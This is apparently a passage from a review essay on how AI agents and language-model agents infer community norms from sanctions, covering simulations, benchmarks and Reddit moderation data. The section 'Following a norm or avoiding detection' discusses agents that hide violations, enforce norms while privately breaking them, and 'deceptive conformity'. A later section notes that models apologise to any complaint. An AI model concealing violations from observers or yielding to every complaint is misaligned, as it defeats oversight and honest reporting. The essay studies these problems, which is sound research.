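Köster and colleagues explain the result by the different skills that enforcing and complying require. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever that agent ate, so practice on the harmless berry also improves enforcement of the important taboo. To comply, an agent must recognise each taboo berry separately. Populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 when there was one taboo and −0.50 when there were two, though the second wasn't quite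 significant in a sample of 15 populations.

The researchers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers, so the experiment doesn't show that a community would develop useful taboos on its own. The result also depends on punishers benefiting from punishing. Where punishing leaves people worse off, an extra rule might give them more punishing to do without making them better at it.

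### Learning norms from the community

Some of these researchers want AI systems to learn norms from the communities they enter. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) say this requires normative competence, the ability to discover from interaction alone, rather than from training, which norms a community enforces. They argue that norms are too numerous, too arbitrary and too quick to change for training data to keep up. In their view, methods that train a model on human preferences or written principles must choose a fixed target in advance, and methods that represent many people's values still treat those values as constant over time.

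Hadfield, one of the paper's co-authors, makes a stronger claim in the title of a 2026 book chapter, *Can AI Be Governed? Only If We Build Normatively Competent AI*. She also worked on both studies of silly rules. Leibo worked on the berry study and the Classifier Norm Model, and he and his colleagues credit Hadfield's help as critical to "the vast majority of ideas and theory" in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Agreement between these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

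The alternative can be more flexible than a fixed list of values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes constitutional approaches, in which developers train a model to criticise and revise its own answers against a written charter. People can read and change the charter much more easily than they can read and change what a neural network has learned about a crowd's dislikes. Anthropic's 2026 constitution also distinguishes rigid rules from judgement that can adapt to new situations. But a model couldn't work out through good judgement alone which feathers the Awá allow on an arrow. To learn arbitrary norms like this one, an agent has to ask somebody or watch how people react.

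Current sanctions would also be better evidence of current norms than texts. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on texts such as children's stories may perpetuate obsolete norms, because the stories reflect the parenting of 10 or 20 years ago. The Classifier Norm Model would lose the advantage of current evidence once its classifier was frozen, so an agent for real communities would need a way to keep learning without forgetting the norms that everyone obeys.

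### Following a norm or avoiding detection

An agent can avoid sanctions by obeying the norm or by keeping others from noticing its violations. Training on sanctions rewards both equally. In the berry game, eating the harmless taboo berry earns four points and a punishment takes away 35. An agent that maximizes only its own points should eat the berry whenever it expects less than about an 11% chance of punishment.

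*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes measuring how far an agent follows a norm for its own sake by how little its compliance depends on outside rewards. An agent that has adopted the taboo would leave the berry alone whether the risk of punishment was 5% or 50%, while one that only fears punishment would eat it if the risk was below about 11%.

In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments with Allelopathic Harvest, agents had little left to plant once nearly all the berries were one colour. Eating turned them grey, which made them look like free-riders. They learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid looking grey, until the researchers changed the game so that agents in groups that had reached this point kept their colour for longer. These agents were not free-riding, but a real free-rider could have used the same trick because the classifier relies on colour.

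The berry study by Köster and colleagues provides some evidence on the other side. After training, they placed each agent alone in a room with only one berry. Agents from groups with two taboos avoided the harmless taboo berry even though no one could punish them. The infants who had watched an adult get angry, by contrast, hesitated only when the adult could see them. However, the agents may never have learned that privacy helps, because in training an offender stayed marked after eating and an agent that met it later could still punish it. A better test would train agents in a world where the mark faded before others arrived.

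Vinitsky and colleagues describe the extra reward as a model of an internal drive, but it only motivates agents to punish others. An agent could eagerly enforce a norm and break it in private, like the insincere enforcers in the experiment with the vinegary wine. A designer could also penalise an agent whenever its classifier predicts that the group would disapprove of what the agent itself is doing, whether or not anyone is watching. The classifier would then have to recognise acts, not just colours.

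Wynn and colleagues warn that better normative competence could make "deceptive conformity" and manipulation easier, and they call for safeguards that keep such agents transparent and under human oversight. This is reasonable, but it means that an agent's motive to comply has to come from something other than its ability to read norms.

### Enforcement without reasons

Agents trained on sanctions also learn what a community punishes without learning why. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles. Someone who understands the sign's purpose can work out that it may no longer matter once the emergency is over. The paper suggests that AI systems should treat rules as stored results of the agreements people would reach, which they can reconsider when circumstances change. An agent that relied on sanctions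 would stay off the road until it had seen enough other drivers use it unpunished.

Not knowing the reasons for rules also makes it hard to prioritize them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system may treat every rule it sees enforced as equally important. This does little harm until the system can't obey them all. It will then neglect important and trivial rules alike, so a delivery robot that was running late might be as willing to speed as to skip a greeting.

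The sanctions themselves may not help an agent tell important rules from silly ones, since eating the poisonous berry and eating the harmless one drew the same punishment. But the researchers point out that important rules should vary between societies only for a reason, while silly rules can vary for any reason or none. An agent that had visited many communities could therefore guess that a rule it found almost everywhere was important.

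Proponents can answer that people often don't know the reasons for their norms either. Köster and colleagues note that individuals usually can't tell which of the many rules they follow are critical to their well-being. Their agents benefited from the taboo on the poisonous berry without knowing it was poisonous, and an agent that insisted on a reason first might have eaten it. Many norms are also arbitrary, so there may be no reason to find. This is a good defence of following unexplained rules in a stable world, but if the berry stopped being poisonous, the agents would have no reason to stop punishing those who ate it.

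The language-model agents that Wynn and colleagues tested copied community members' personal habits along with the enforced norm. The researchers want future agents to consider whether the community would still have sanctioned a response if one feature of it had been different. An agent that could do this could work out that the Awá object to the bright feathers and not to the man's conversation. But identifying the offence wouldn't reveal what the feathers mean to them, or whether a rule the agent was helping to enforce was just.

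## Language-model agents in simulated societies

An agent that learns by trial and error may need millions of time steps to find out what its group punishes. A language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can change its behaviour straight away in response to a rebuke. If a waiter complains that it forgot the tip, for example, it can tip on the next visit. But its training text also covers the American custom of tipping, so the complaint may have had little influence on that tip.

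### How a sanction reaches a generative agent

A generative agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what a simulated person does. *Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 of them in a small virtual town. Each agent keeps a complete record of its experiences in ordinary sentences. Over time it combines these memories into more general conclusions, called reflections. To plan, it retrieves the memories and reflections that seem relevant and gives them to the model.

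Suppose a waiter scolds a language-model agent for leaving without tipping. The model receives the complaint as a message, which can immediately affect the agent's reply. The agent then stores a memory that the waiter was angry about the missing tip, and may later add a reflection that people here expect customers to tip. On the agent's next visit, the complaint affects its behavior only if it retrieves one of these entries. The agent can therefore break a norm even when its memory contains evidence of that norm.

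A sanction can also be a penalty, such as 20 points off the agent's score. In reinforcement learning, a penalty changes the agent's network, but a language model that isn't being retrained can learn from the penalty only by reading about it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* similarly treats sanctions as information in an agent's context rather than as numerical rewards. A bystander who reads about a sanction could then learn as much from it as the target does.

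### Working out whose word counts

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) gave a generative agent the task of finding out which authority its community obeys. In their simulated village, agents can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums, and one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The other villagers follow fixed rules and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit. The generative agent is a newcomer that runs on GPT-4 and starts with only the instruction to be a good citizen.

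Its normative module prompts the model to judge whether the community would criticise a possible harvest, and whether each chieftain would. The module gives every chieftain a weight, which the weighted majority algorithm lowers after each of that chieftain's wrong predictions. Suppose that three chieftains start with equal weights, that each error halves a weight, and that only Ophilia recommends apples. If the community accepts apple-picking three times, the other two chieftains fall to an eighth of their starting weight, and Ophilia holds 80% of the total.

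This makes each sanction more informative than if it were evidence about only one fruit. A newcomer that has learned to follow Ophilia can switch to plums when she does, before anyone criticises it.

In one experiment, the villagers ignored the only chieftain and criticised anyone who obeyed. The newcomer with the module often obeyed the chieftain anyway when there was one other villager, but almost never when there were five. With five, a baseline agent without the module still obeyed much of the time. In a second experiment, all the villagers followed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the baseline agent often failed to settle on it.

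These are early results from three trials per setting, and a newer model might not need the module. The experiments also don't show that the agent learned from criticism, because it could have copied the villagers, who picked the fruit they wanted others to pick. They don't show that it learned whom to follow either, because the right chieftain recommended apples, and an agent that had learned only to pick apples would have scored just as well. Having the chieftain change fruit partway through would have shown which of these the agent had learned.

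### Norms that spread through conversation

Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, built an architecture named CRSEC after its four modules: Creation and Representation, Spreading, Evaluation, and Compliance. They tested it with ten agents in a virtual café, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Three of the agents are "norm entrepreneurs", who start with personal norms and try to persuade others to adopt them. The creation module writes these norms from each entrepreneur's description. It stores each norm as a sentence, with an importance score from 1 to 100 and a label for whether the norm describes what people usually do or what they ought to do.

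When an agent sees behaviour that conflicts with its norms, it decides whether to speak up. If it does, the listener uses the language model to extract any norm from the conversation. The listener also extracts norms from its own thoughts about what it has seen. Before accepting a norm, it checks that the norm matches the conversation, isn't a duplicate, has the right label and doesn't contradict a norm it already holds. It later merges related norms into more general ones. The compliance module supplies the accepted norms whenever the agent plans or acts.

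The check for contradictions also means that an agent that has accepted a false norm will reject the true norm that contradicts it, however many people repeat it. An observer that kept both as candidates could use later evidence to decide between them.

For example, a customer told Carlos, a keen smoker, that smoking indoors was harmful, and he apologised and put out his cigarette. Twelve minutes later he was smoking again, and a norm entrepreneur told him that the café strictly prohibited it. Carlos then stored the norm, and the next day he obeyed it and corrected another smoker.

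In all five runs, every agent had adopted and was following the norms against smoking indoors and being loud in public by the end of the second day. Tipping also became a norm in every run, although the agents had started out evenly divided about it. Thirty human evaluators gave the architecture an average of 5.63 out of 7, but only about 5.1 for how agents inferred norms from observation. They also noticed that the agents rated nearly every norm between 80 and 100 for importance.

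The simulation shows that agents can pass norms on, but it is weak evidence that they can infer them from sanctions. The second rebuke stated the norm, so Carlos did not have to infer it. The entrepreneurs' descriptions also favoured quiet and smoke-free rooms from the start, and the language models' training data certainly included text about all three norms. Ren and colleagues leave the study of sanctions as a way of spreading norms to future work.

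### Separating inference from prior knowledge

Following a norm that a model initially considered unlikely is much better evidence that it can learn from sanctions than following one it already expected. Suppose a model initially assigns a 95% probability to a norm that diners must tip, and a waiter's ambiguous shout triples the odds. The probability rises to 98% and the model leaves a tip, but it would have tipped without the shout. If the restaurant instead forbids tipping, and the model initially assigns such a ban a 0.1% probability, it would need seven equally informative shouts to raise that probability above 50%.

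Researchers can therefore reverse a familiar norm or invent an arbitrary one. This isn't enough on its own, because a newcomer can follow an arbitrary norm by copying everyone else. To find out what the sanctions contribute, researchers would need to run the same society in three versions:

| Version | What the newcomer sees | How to interpret success |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions present | Acts and the sanctions they drew | It could come from sanctions, imitation or prior knowledge |
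| Sanctions absent | The same acts without any sanctions | It must come from imitation or prior knowledge |
| Sanctions shuffled | The same acts, with as many sanctions attached to random ones | The newcomer doesn't need to know which act drew which sanction |

If a model does better in the first version than in the other two, it is learning from which acts people punish. The shuffled version also shows whether the model will confidently state a norm to explain sanctions that have no pattern. Few studies isolate sanctions this way, but several recent ones at least hide the norm from the newcomer.

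### Tests that hide the norm

In NormGym, Li and colleagues placed newcomers in settings such as a café under one of 50 hidden norms. One norm forbids a particular door, another lets agents move only on even-numbered turns, and others require a zigzag queue. For 200 steps, a red X marks any agent that breaks the norm. After that, the newcomer can no longer revise its belief about the norm and has to complete new tasks in which the shortest route violates it.

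| Newcomer | Tasks completed without a violation, same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the norm in its instructions | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was identifying the norm rather than following it. The human score reflects the best of about four attempts per norm, since fifty people each tried two of 25 norms. The average person may have done much worse.

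The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. They learned little from other agents' compliance, perhaps partly because the design gives a newcomer a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else. Even so, about 30 of the 173 moves that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored would have been visible at any one time.

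Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely copying the other agents. They took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody sanctioned. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. This is good evidence that it can use sanctions to tell norms from habits, but only for norms that were already easy for it.

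Training a much smaller model on some of the norms raised its success rate on the other norms from zero to at most 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

In a debate set up by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer answers difficult exam questions alongside two other agents. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as beginning with the invented word "gramblix". If the newcomer breaks the norm, they reply "No response." This sanction contains almost no information, much like silence after an unwelcome post in an online forum.

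Wynn and colleagues found that a record of the last ten debates wasn't enough for a newcomer agent to learn a community's norms, even when the agent used a version of Claude Sonnet. The agent did much better with a module that edited its message before sending it. They compared four designs for this module. "Direct Edit" makes the message resemble those of community members, and "Infer + Edit" first writes down the rule those messages seem to follow. "Contrastive" compares accepted messages with sanctioned ones, and "Theory of Mind" estimates what each member believes and enforces.

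Direct Edit had the best average, following the norm about 61% of the time. It learns only from examples of compliance, so its success is not evidence about learning from sanctions.

The newcomer also copied members' harmless habits, though somewhat less when it had modules for tracking sanctions. Copying everything is sensible when it has no drawback, since a message with the right symbol and three unnecessary ones still gets an answer. To learn which symbols it could leave out, the newcomer would have to omit one and risk being ignored.

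Wynn and colleagues then made it harder for a newcomer to copy the members' habits and still do the task. Members had habits such as opening with a sonnet, and the newcomer's messages were limited to 200 words. The strongest model's success at both the task and the norm fell by more than half. The word limit itself may explain some of the fall, but a newcomer that understood the norm should have cut the sonnet before anything else.

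Using invented norms doesn't completely remove the effects of training, either. With Direct Edit, one model followed the rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time but the equivalent rule for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. Across all modules and models, the norm with the highest compliance rate was to write at least three paragraphs, which language models often do anyway.

To measure such habits, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, put six models into simulated group chats with opposite norms. For example, one group might expect members to use titles and another to use first names. The models followed informal norms of address 99% of the time and formal ones 64% of the time. Testing only informal chats would have greatly overestimated how well the models adapt.

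Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to break a norm in a smaller share of their later acts if they had seen it in action more often before first breaking it. The correlations were −0.33 and −0.24, while four open-weight models, which anyone can download, showed no clear relationship. The pattern could be a sign of learning, but norms that are easy to follow might also produce it. For example, a model that naturally uses first names will break a norm of informality late, after seeing many examples, and rarely break it again. The open-weight models' results make this explanation less likely, because easy norms should have produced the pattern in them too.

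The chats don't show how much of the adaptation was due to sanctions. The group sanctioned the model at least once in over 99% of the episodes in which it broke a norm, so there are almost no norm-breaking episodes without sanctions for comparison.

### Detecting violations of a known norm

Observers also need to recognise violations that nobody punishes, because otherwise they can't estimate the enforcement rate. He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) tested this part separately in *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*. They gave three models ten household norms, such as not entering an occupied bathroom, and 80 short stories about a family, then asked which norms the family had broken.

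ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human judges on whether a case was a violation 86% of the time, Mixtral 81% and Llama 2 58%. ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that the humans found and reported a violation in 4% of the cases where they found none. These error rates and its 86% agreement imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have been right about 79% of the time, nearly as often as Mixtral and much more often than Llama 2.

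An observer that misses so many violations will overestimate enforcement. Suppose people commit 100 violations and others punish 20 of them. If the observer notices all 20 but only half of the other 80, it will count 60 violations and put the enforcement rate at 33% instead of 20%. It would then treat each unpunished violation as stronger evidence against the norm than it is.

The models were more accurate on prohibitions (82% on average) than on obligations (68%). He and colleagues suggest that prohibitions may be more common in the training text. Obligations are also harder because a violation may leave no event in the story, which is also a problem for mining algorithms. All three models are now old, so the size of these gaps may be different in newer models.

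### When language models do the punishing

A newcomer may also have to interpret sanctions from other language models. These sanctions don't always work the way human ones do. The option to punish raised contributions in most of the cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that it lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison.

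Models may also punish for different reasons than people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no relationship between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Revenge may partly explain antisocial punishment among people, but it wouldn't explain similar behaviour in these agents, so an observer that assumed human motives would be wrong to look for it.

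*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o punished every time unless the researchers gave them distinct personalities. If everybody punishes selfishness, a sanction can be good evidence of a norm but gives no information about the individual punisher. The agents also ignored whether a partner had punished selfish behaviour until the researchers prompted them to think about the partner. They then trusted punishers more, as people do.

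Other simulations let agents choose or run the institutions that punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents decide each round whether to join a group that can reward and punish its members or one that can't. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections, and lets researchers vary how transparent punishment is. Secret punishment might still discipline its target, but a newcomer couldn't learn from it. These experiments study cooperation, so they don't test whether an outsider could work out the group's norms from its sanctions.

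### What words add and how they mislead

Verbal criticism can clarify a norm that many silent sanctions would leave ambiguous. In Sarkar and colleagues' village, one sample criticism identifies both the offence (harvesting apples) and what the community expects (harvesting berries). A newcomer who understood it wouldn't need to mine a record of events or compare sanctioned villagers with unsanctioned ones.

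If a visitor who crosses the lawn explains that he was fetching a lost child, and the onlookers accept this, the newcomer learns that a norm exists and when people make an exception. An apology suggests that the offender recognises the norm, but he may still break it again. Carlos lit another cigarette 12 minutes after apologising.

A model may apologise simply because somebody complained. Jacniacki and Bilski counted how often models backed down within three turns of a sanction, for example by apologising or retracting what they had written. Claude Opus 4.7 did so after 84% of sanctions and Mistral Medium 3.1 after 58%. Models backed down more often after direct criticism (80%) than after mockery (61%), perhaps because they didn't recognise the mockery as a sanction. But a model that gave in to every complaint would get a perfect score on this measure. To detect such a model, some members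 of the chat would have to complain about acts that break no norm.

Models can also invent purposes for symbols and words that have none. In one of Wynn and colleagues' debates, the norm required a single symbol, and the other members' habits included a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer described the norm as requiring all four and gave them purposes, claiming, for instance, that the triangle marked secondary points in lists.

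The reasons agents give one another can be just as unreliable. In a sample dialogue from Sarkar and colleagues' village, Alice criticises her neighbours for rushing to pick apples and reminds them that the elders taught them to diversify the harvest. The others agree, and then all four pick bananas. They keep picking them at nearly every step while repeating that diversity is essential. A newcomer who believed what they said, instead of watching what they harvested, would pick peaches or plums rather than bananas.

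## How norm identification is tested in simulated societies

Norms inferred from a real community are hard to check because communities seldom have an agreed list of their norms. In a simulated society, the designer writes the norms and can compare them with those an observer infers. The designer can also rerun the society with one change, such as fewer sanctions.

Designers have less control when language models play the other members, so Jacniacki and Bilski audited their simulated group chats. The scripted members broke their own norm in only 2.1% of episodes. But when the newcomer broke it, the sanction matched the type the researchers had specified only about 72% of the time. They suspect that most mismatches were labelling errors by the language model that judged the chats. Whether the sanctions or the labels were wrong, comparisons between types of sanction, such as criticism and mockery,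 are less exact than they appear.

### What the scores measure

Researchers have scored norm identification in at least six ways, which makes results hard to compare.

| Score | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that hold the norm | 77% of agents that kept records of earlier visits | Whether they would have accepted a false norm as readily |
| Time until all agents hold it | 7 iterations when agents could ask anyone who knew the norm, 91 when they could ask only punishers | The same |
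| Number of candidate norms | 9 to 57 in the restaurant, depending on the thresholds | Whether the true norm is among them |
| Exact match with the true norm | The robot arm that moved blocks | Different rules that have the same effect |
| Precision and recall of behaviour | Trips across a graph | False beliefs that don't affect the tested behaviour |
| Group payoff | Berries eaten | Whether anyone identified a norm |

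The first two scores suit a designer who wants a society to agree quickly. Accuracy matters more for a newcomer, so the choice is mainly between a score that compares rules and one that compares behaviour.

A designer might forbid a robot to put green squares in zone 1, and an observer might infer that no green block may go there. If the only green block is a square, the two rules allow exactly the same arrangements, so the observer fails an exact-match test but gets 100% for both precision and recall. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* uses a similar pair of rules to explain why it scores behaviour instead of requiring an exact match.

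The scores change if the robot also has to place a green triangle. With three zones, the true rule allows six arrangements of the two blocks (two places for the square times three for the triangle). The inferred rule allows only four of these, so precision is still 100% but recall falls to 67%. If the true and inferred rules were swapped, precision would be 67% and recall 100%. A behavioural score therefore depends on the tasks in the test, and a test without a triangle can't distinguish these rules.

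A model can also behave well while holding false beliefs about the norm. Li and colleagues split each model's final description of the norm in NormGym into separate rules. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated, 43% were requirements that did not exist and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct. Yet Claude Opus 5 completed more tasks without a violation. In one case, it described a queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. These extra rules don't affect the main score as long as the model can still reach its goals.

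Judging beliefs directly is less objective than counting violations. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the rules, including its own. It also graded how closely beliefs matched the true norm, and human raters agreed with its grades in about 70% of 300 checks. The raters saw the model's explanations first, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Three methods on the same graph

Cranefield and colleagues ran the best-known direct comparison. On their graph of 35 places with seven norms, they tested their Bayesian method against Savarimuthu and colleagues' data-mining methods and the version of Oren and Meneguzzi's plan-recognition method that allows for violations. Each observer watched the same kind of trips, with sanctions, and then planned its own. The table gives precision followed by recall after 20 observed trips.

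| Travellers who ignored the norms | Bayesian | Data mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%, 96% | 45%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
| 30% | 67%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| 60% | 62%, 81% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 100% | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The Bayesian method did far better than the others but was not very accurate. At a violation rate of 30%, about a third of the trips it generated broke a norm.

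Cranefield and colleagues attribute the other methods' low scores to inferring too many norms, which ruled out trips that were allowed. The variation between runs supports this. At a 30% violation rate, the figures for data mining are consistent with a precision of 100% in one run out of 20 and zero in the rest. An observer that infers too many prohibitions may find no trip it is allowed to make. The test would then apparently give it the same zero as an observer that broke a norm on every trip, even though it made no trips.

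The number of runs is uncertain. The paper reports 50 repetitions, but it also gives an average of 7.35 inferred norms for one setting, which is possible with whole-number counts from 20 runs but not from 50.

Several features of the test favoured the Bayesian method. The designers wrote the seven norms in its language, so it could express all of them. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge a possible mismatch with the other methods but consider the comparison valid because they scored behaviour rather than rules. This answers only part of the objection, because a method that can't express "from the gate, go straight to the lane" may also be unable to produce that behaviour. The simulated travellers also chose their routes exactly as the Bayesian method assumes.

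The Bayesian observer also adopted a fixed number of top-ranked norms, 18 in nearly every run. Even if these included all seven real norms, the other 11 were false or redundant. Under the same rule, it would have adopted 18 norms in a society that had none.

The data-mining methods, by contrast, may have run without their second stage, in which the observer asks other agents about its candidate norms. Cranefield and colleagues never mention this stage, so observers using these methods probably acted on every candidate they found. A fairer comparison would let all three observers ask the same number of questions.

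Punishers responded to about 98% of violations, which should have helped data mining. However, when only 1% of travellers ignored the norms, there were very few violations to punish. An observer watching 20 trips would see an average of 0.2 by such travellers. If each trip had five steps, it would also see about one non-normative punishment, so most of the punishments it tried to explain would have been unrelated to any norm.

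The graph may have been a poor test of plan recognition too. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* mentions that it was a tree, in which only one direct route connects any two places. If travellers took direct routes, they had no alternatives to avoid, so comparing routes would reveal little. The Bayesian method could then treat a route as evidence against the norms it broke, but never as evidence for a norm.

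The later study repeated the test with its own random search method. At a 1% violation rate, the method had 68% precision and 90% recall, close to the original Bayesian results. At 30%, it was about 7% worse on precision and 5% worse on recall. An observer can therefore search a much larger space of norms without losing much accuracy. But the study took the other methods' results from the 2016 paper, so it doesn't show how they would do under fairer conditions.

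### Shared testbeds

A shared testbed would keep researchers from each choosing a society that suits their own method. Researchers have used Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from Google DeepMind, to study norm learning, including in the experiment with apple orchards and a polluted river. But Melting Pot tests how well agents do alongside others, and an agent can do well without being able to state a norm. Concordia, also from Google DeepMind, is a toolkit for building simulations with language-model agents. To measure norm inference with it, researchers have to design their own experiment.

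Li and colleagues compared NormGym with 15 other benchmarks, including Melting Pot but not Concordia. By their count, none of the 15 sanctions agents or gives them similar social feedback. Sotopia, for example, puts language models in social scenes governed by familiar conventions, while ARC-AGI-3 has hidden rules but no society to enforce them. The comparison leaves out two recent tests that measure responses to sanctions, SCENE and the debates run by Wynn and colleagues. Norm inference now has at least three dedicated tests, but all are for language models, and nobody has yet run the mining, plan-recognition and Bayesian methods on them.

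Sanctions are unusually reliable in these tests because nearly every violation draws a response. Enforcement in the 2016 comparison was almost as strict, and the rare mistaken punishments were random. None of these tests measures whether an observer can estimate an unknown enforcement rate, connect a delayed rebuke to an earlier act, or account for sanctions it never sees.

The societies are also too orderly. NormGym and SCENE each have one focal norm at a time. Cranefield and colleagues used seven norms but did not test what happens when norms conflict, for example if one requires visitors to use the bridge and another forbids it after dark. New agents replace those that leave NormGym, but they follow the same fixed norm. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* let punishers move away, but it counted how many agents still held the norm, not whether agents were right to drop it.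 Li and colleagues acknowledge that real settings may have noisy feedback and changing norms, but leave both for future work.

### A test that would separate the methods

A better test would vary the conditions each method depends on. All observers would see the same events, but the designer would not tell them which condition they were in.

| What to vary | Conditions to compare | What a difference would show |
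|---|---|---|
| Enforcement rate | 98%, 25% and 5% | Whether the observer can estimate the rate or only assume it |
| Compliance rate | 99%, 70% and 30% | Whether it can learn from both obedience and violations |
| Delay | Immediately or five steps later | Whether it blames whatever happened last |
| Visibility | The observer sees all sanctions or half of them | Whether it mistakes hidden enforcement for tolerance |
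| Punishers | Fair, or biased against one group | Whether it considers motives |
| Cost of routes | Equal, or one route is muddy | Whether it mistakes inconvenience for a prohibition |
| Norms | None, one, or two that conflict | Whether it invents norms, and how it handles conflicts |
| Change halfway through | None, the norm ends, or the punishers leave | Whether it can tell a lapsed norm from an unenforced one |

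The designer should write some norms in each method's language and some in a language that none of them uses. The simulated members should choose their actions in a way that no method assumes. To test language models, the designer would also have to use norms that the models could not already know or expect.

Testing every combination would take 1,296 settings, so it would be more practical to start from one ordinary society and change one condition at a time, then try a few combinations that seem likely to cause problems, such as rare enforcement by biased punishers. Each setting also needs enough runs. If a method succeeds half the time, 20 runs give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 runs.

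Baselines would show how much of a score is due to norm inference. One baseline would ignore norms. NormGym includes a planner that does this, and it scores 0% because the shortest route in every test task breaks the norm. The 2016 comparison had no such baseline, so it is unclear how many trips would have complied by chance. Another baseline would copy the most common behaviour, and a third would be given the norms from the start.

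Researchers should also test each method with part of it removed. Tan and Ong did this with their model of how people infer norms, and found that its inferences were accurate only when it accounted for both desires and norms. Removing either the sanctions or the routes from the Bayesian method's evidence would show how much each contributes in a given society.

The evidence is sometimes too weak for any observer to identify the norm, so the test needs a reference observer that knows the true enforcement rate, the compliance rate and the punishers' motives, and uses Bayes' rule correctly. If this observer gives a norm a probability of only 60% after 20 trips, a method that also reports 60% has done well. A report of 99% would be overconfident or right only by luck.

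### The cost of a false norm

Scoring only violations rewards observers that infer too many prohibitions. In NormGym, an agent loses 20 points for a violation and 0.1 for each step. If obeying a norm makes a trip ten steps longer, the agent loses one point, so an agent maximizing its points should take the longer route whenever it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the norm is real. The main score ignores the extra steps unless the agent runs out of time. This makes sense for a benchmark of compliance, but it means agents are penalized very little for obeying false norms.

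Wynn and colleagues set a word limit that made some false norms more burdensome to follow, since an unnecessary sonnet would take up about half of a message. They also recorded how often the newcomer copied at least one habit that nobody enforced, which is a useful measure of false norms even when copying has no drawback.

The new test should therefore count violations and needlessly lost opportunities separately. It could then combine them into one cost:

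cost = *v* × violations + *d* × permitted opportunities given up

Here *v* is the harm done by one violation and *d* is the value of one lost opportunity. Suppose that in 100 trips, a careless observer commits 20 violations and gives up nothing, while a cautious one commits two violations and gives up 50 permitted opportunities. If *v* is 5 and *d* is 1, the careless observer's total loss is 100 and the cautious one's is 60. If both are 1, the totals are 20 and 52. The cautious observer does better only when *v* is more than about 2.8 times *d*.

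This affects how to judge sanctions as evidence. In the 2016 test with frequent violations, sanctions raised the Bayesian observer's precision and lowered its recall. That would help a newcomer for whom violations have serious consequences, but might harm one that loses more by staying off permitted routes. If the observer can also punish others, the evaluation should count the innocent agents it punishes for breaking norms that don't exist.

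## Reading community norms from content moderation records

When a moderator removes a post from an online forum, the removal is a sanction, and the forum's software often records it. Large forums have produced millions of these records, so researchers can look for norms in real communities as well as simulated ones. They can sometimes check their results against a forum's written rules.

Most of this work concerns Reddit, which has more than a million communities, called subreddits, most of them run by volunteer moderators. A typical study collects comments that moderators removed and comments they left up, and trains a classifier for each community to distinguish them. Researchers then group communities whose classifiers make similar predictions, read the comments that each group would remove, and describe the norm. Unlike the Prohibition Norm Identification (PNI) algorithm, this procedure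 compares behavior that was punished with behavior that was not. If the word "lunch" appears as often in the comments left up as in those removed, the classifier learns to ignore it.

### How the 2018 study worked

*The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) was the first large study of this kind. From May 2016 to March 2017, the researchers saved public Reddit comments as people posted them and checked each one again 24 hours later. Reddit replaced a comment's text with "removed" if a moderator had taken it down, or "deleted" if its author had. The researchers could then find the original wording in their own copy.

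The initial dataset had about 4.6 million removed comments. The researchers discarded more than a million that were replies to other removed comments, because moderators often remove the replies along with the comment that caused the trouble. They also excluded communities with fewer than 5,000 removals and those that mainly used languages other than English. This left 2,831,664 removed comments from 100 communities.

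Each community's classifier was trained on equal numbers of that community's removed and surviving comments. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.4%. If this score refers only to the removed comments, it is only slightly better than the 67% a classifier would score by always predicting removal.

Next, they ran each community's classifier on the removed comments from all 100 communities to predict whether that community's moderators would have removed them. They sorted the communities into ten groups by these predictions. Six groups had between three and 43 members, and the other four had one each. They then looked for norms at three scales.

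| Scale | Comments examined | Norms found | Examples of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro (nearly all communities) | Those that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove | 8 | Personal attacks, racist or homophobic hate speech, criticism of moderators |
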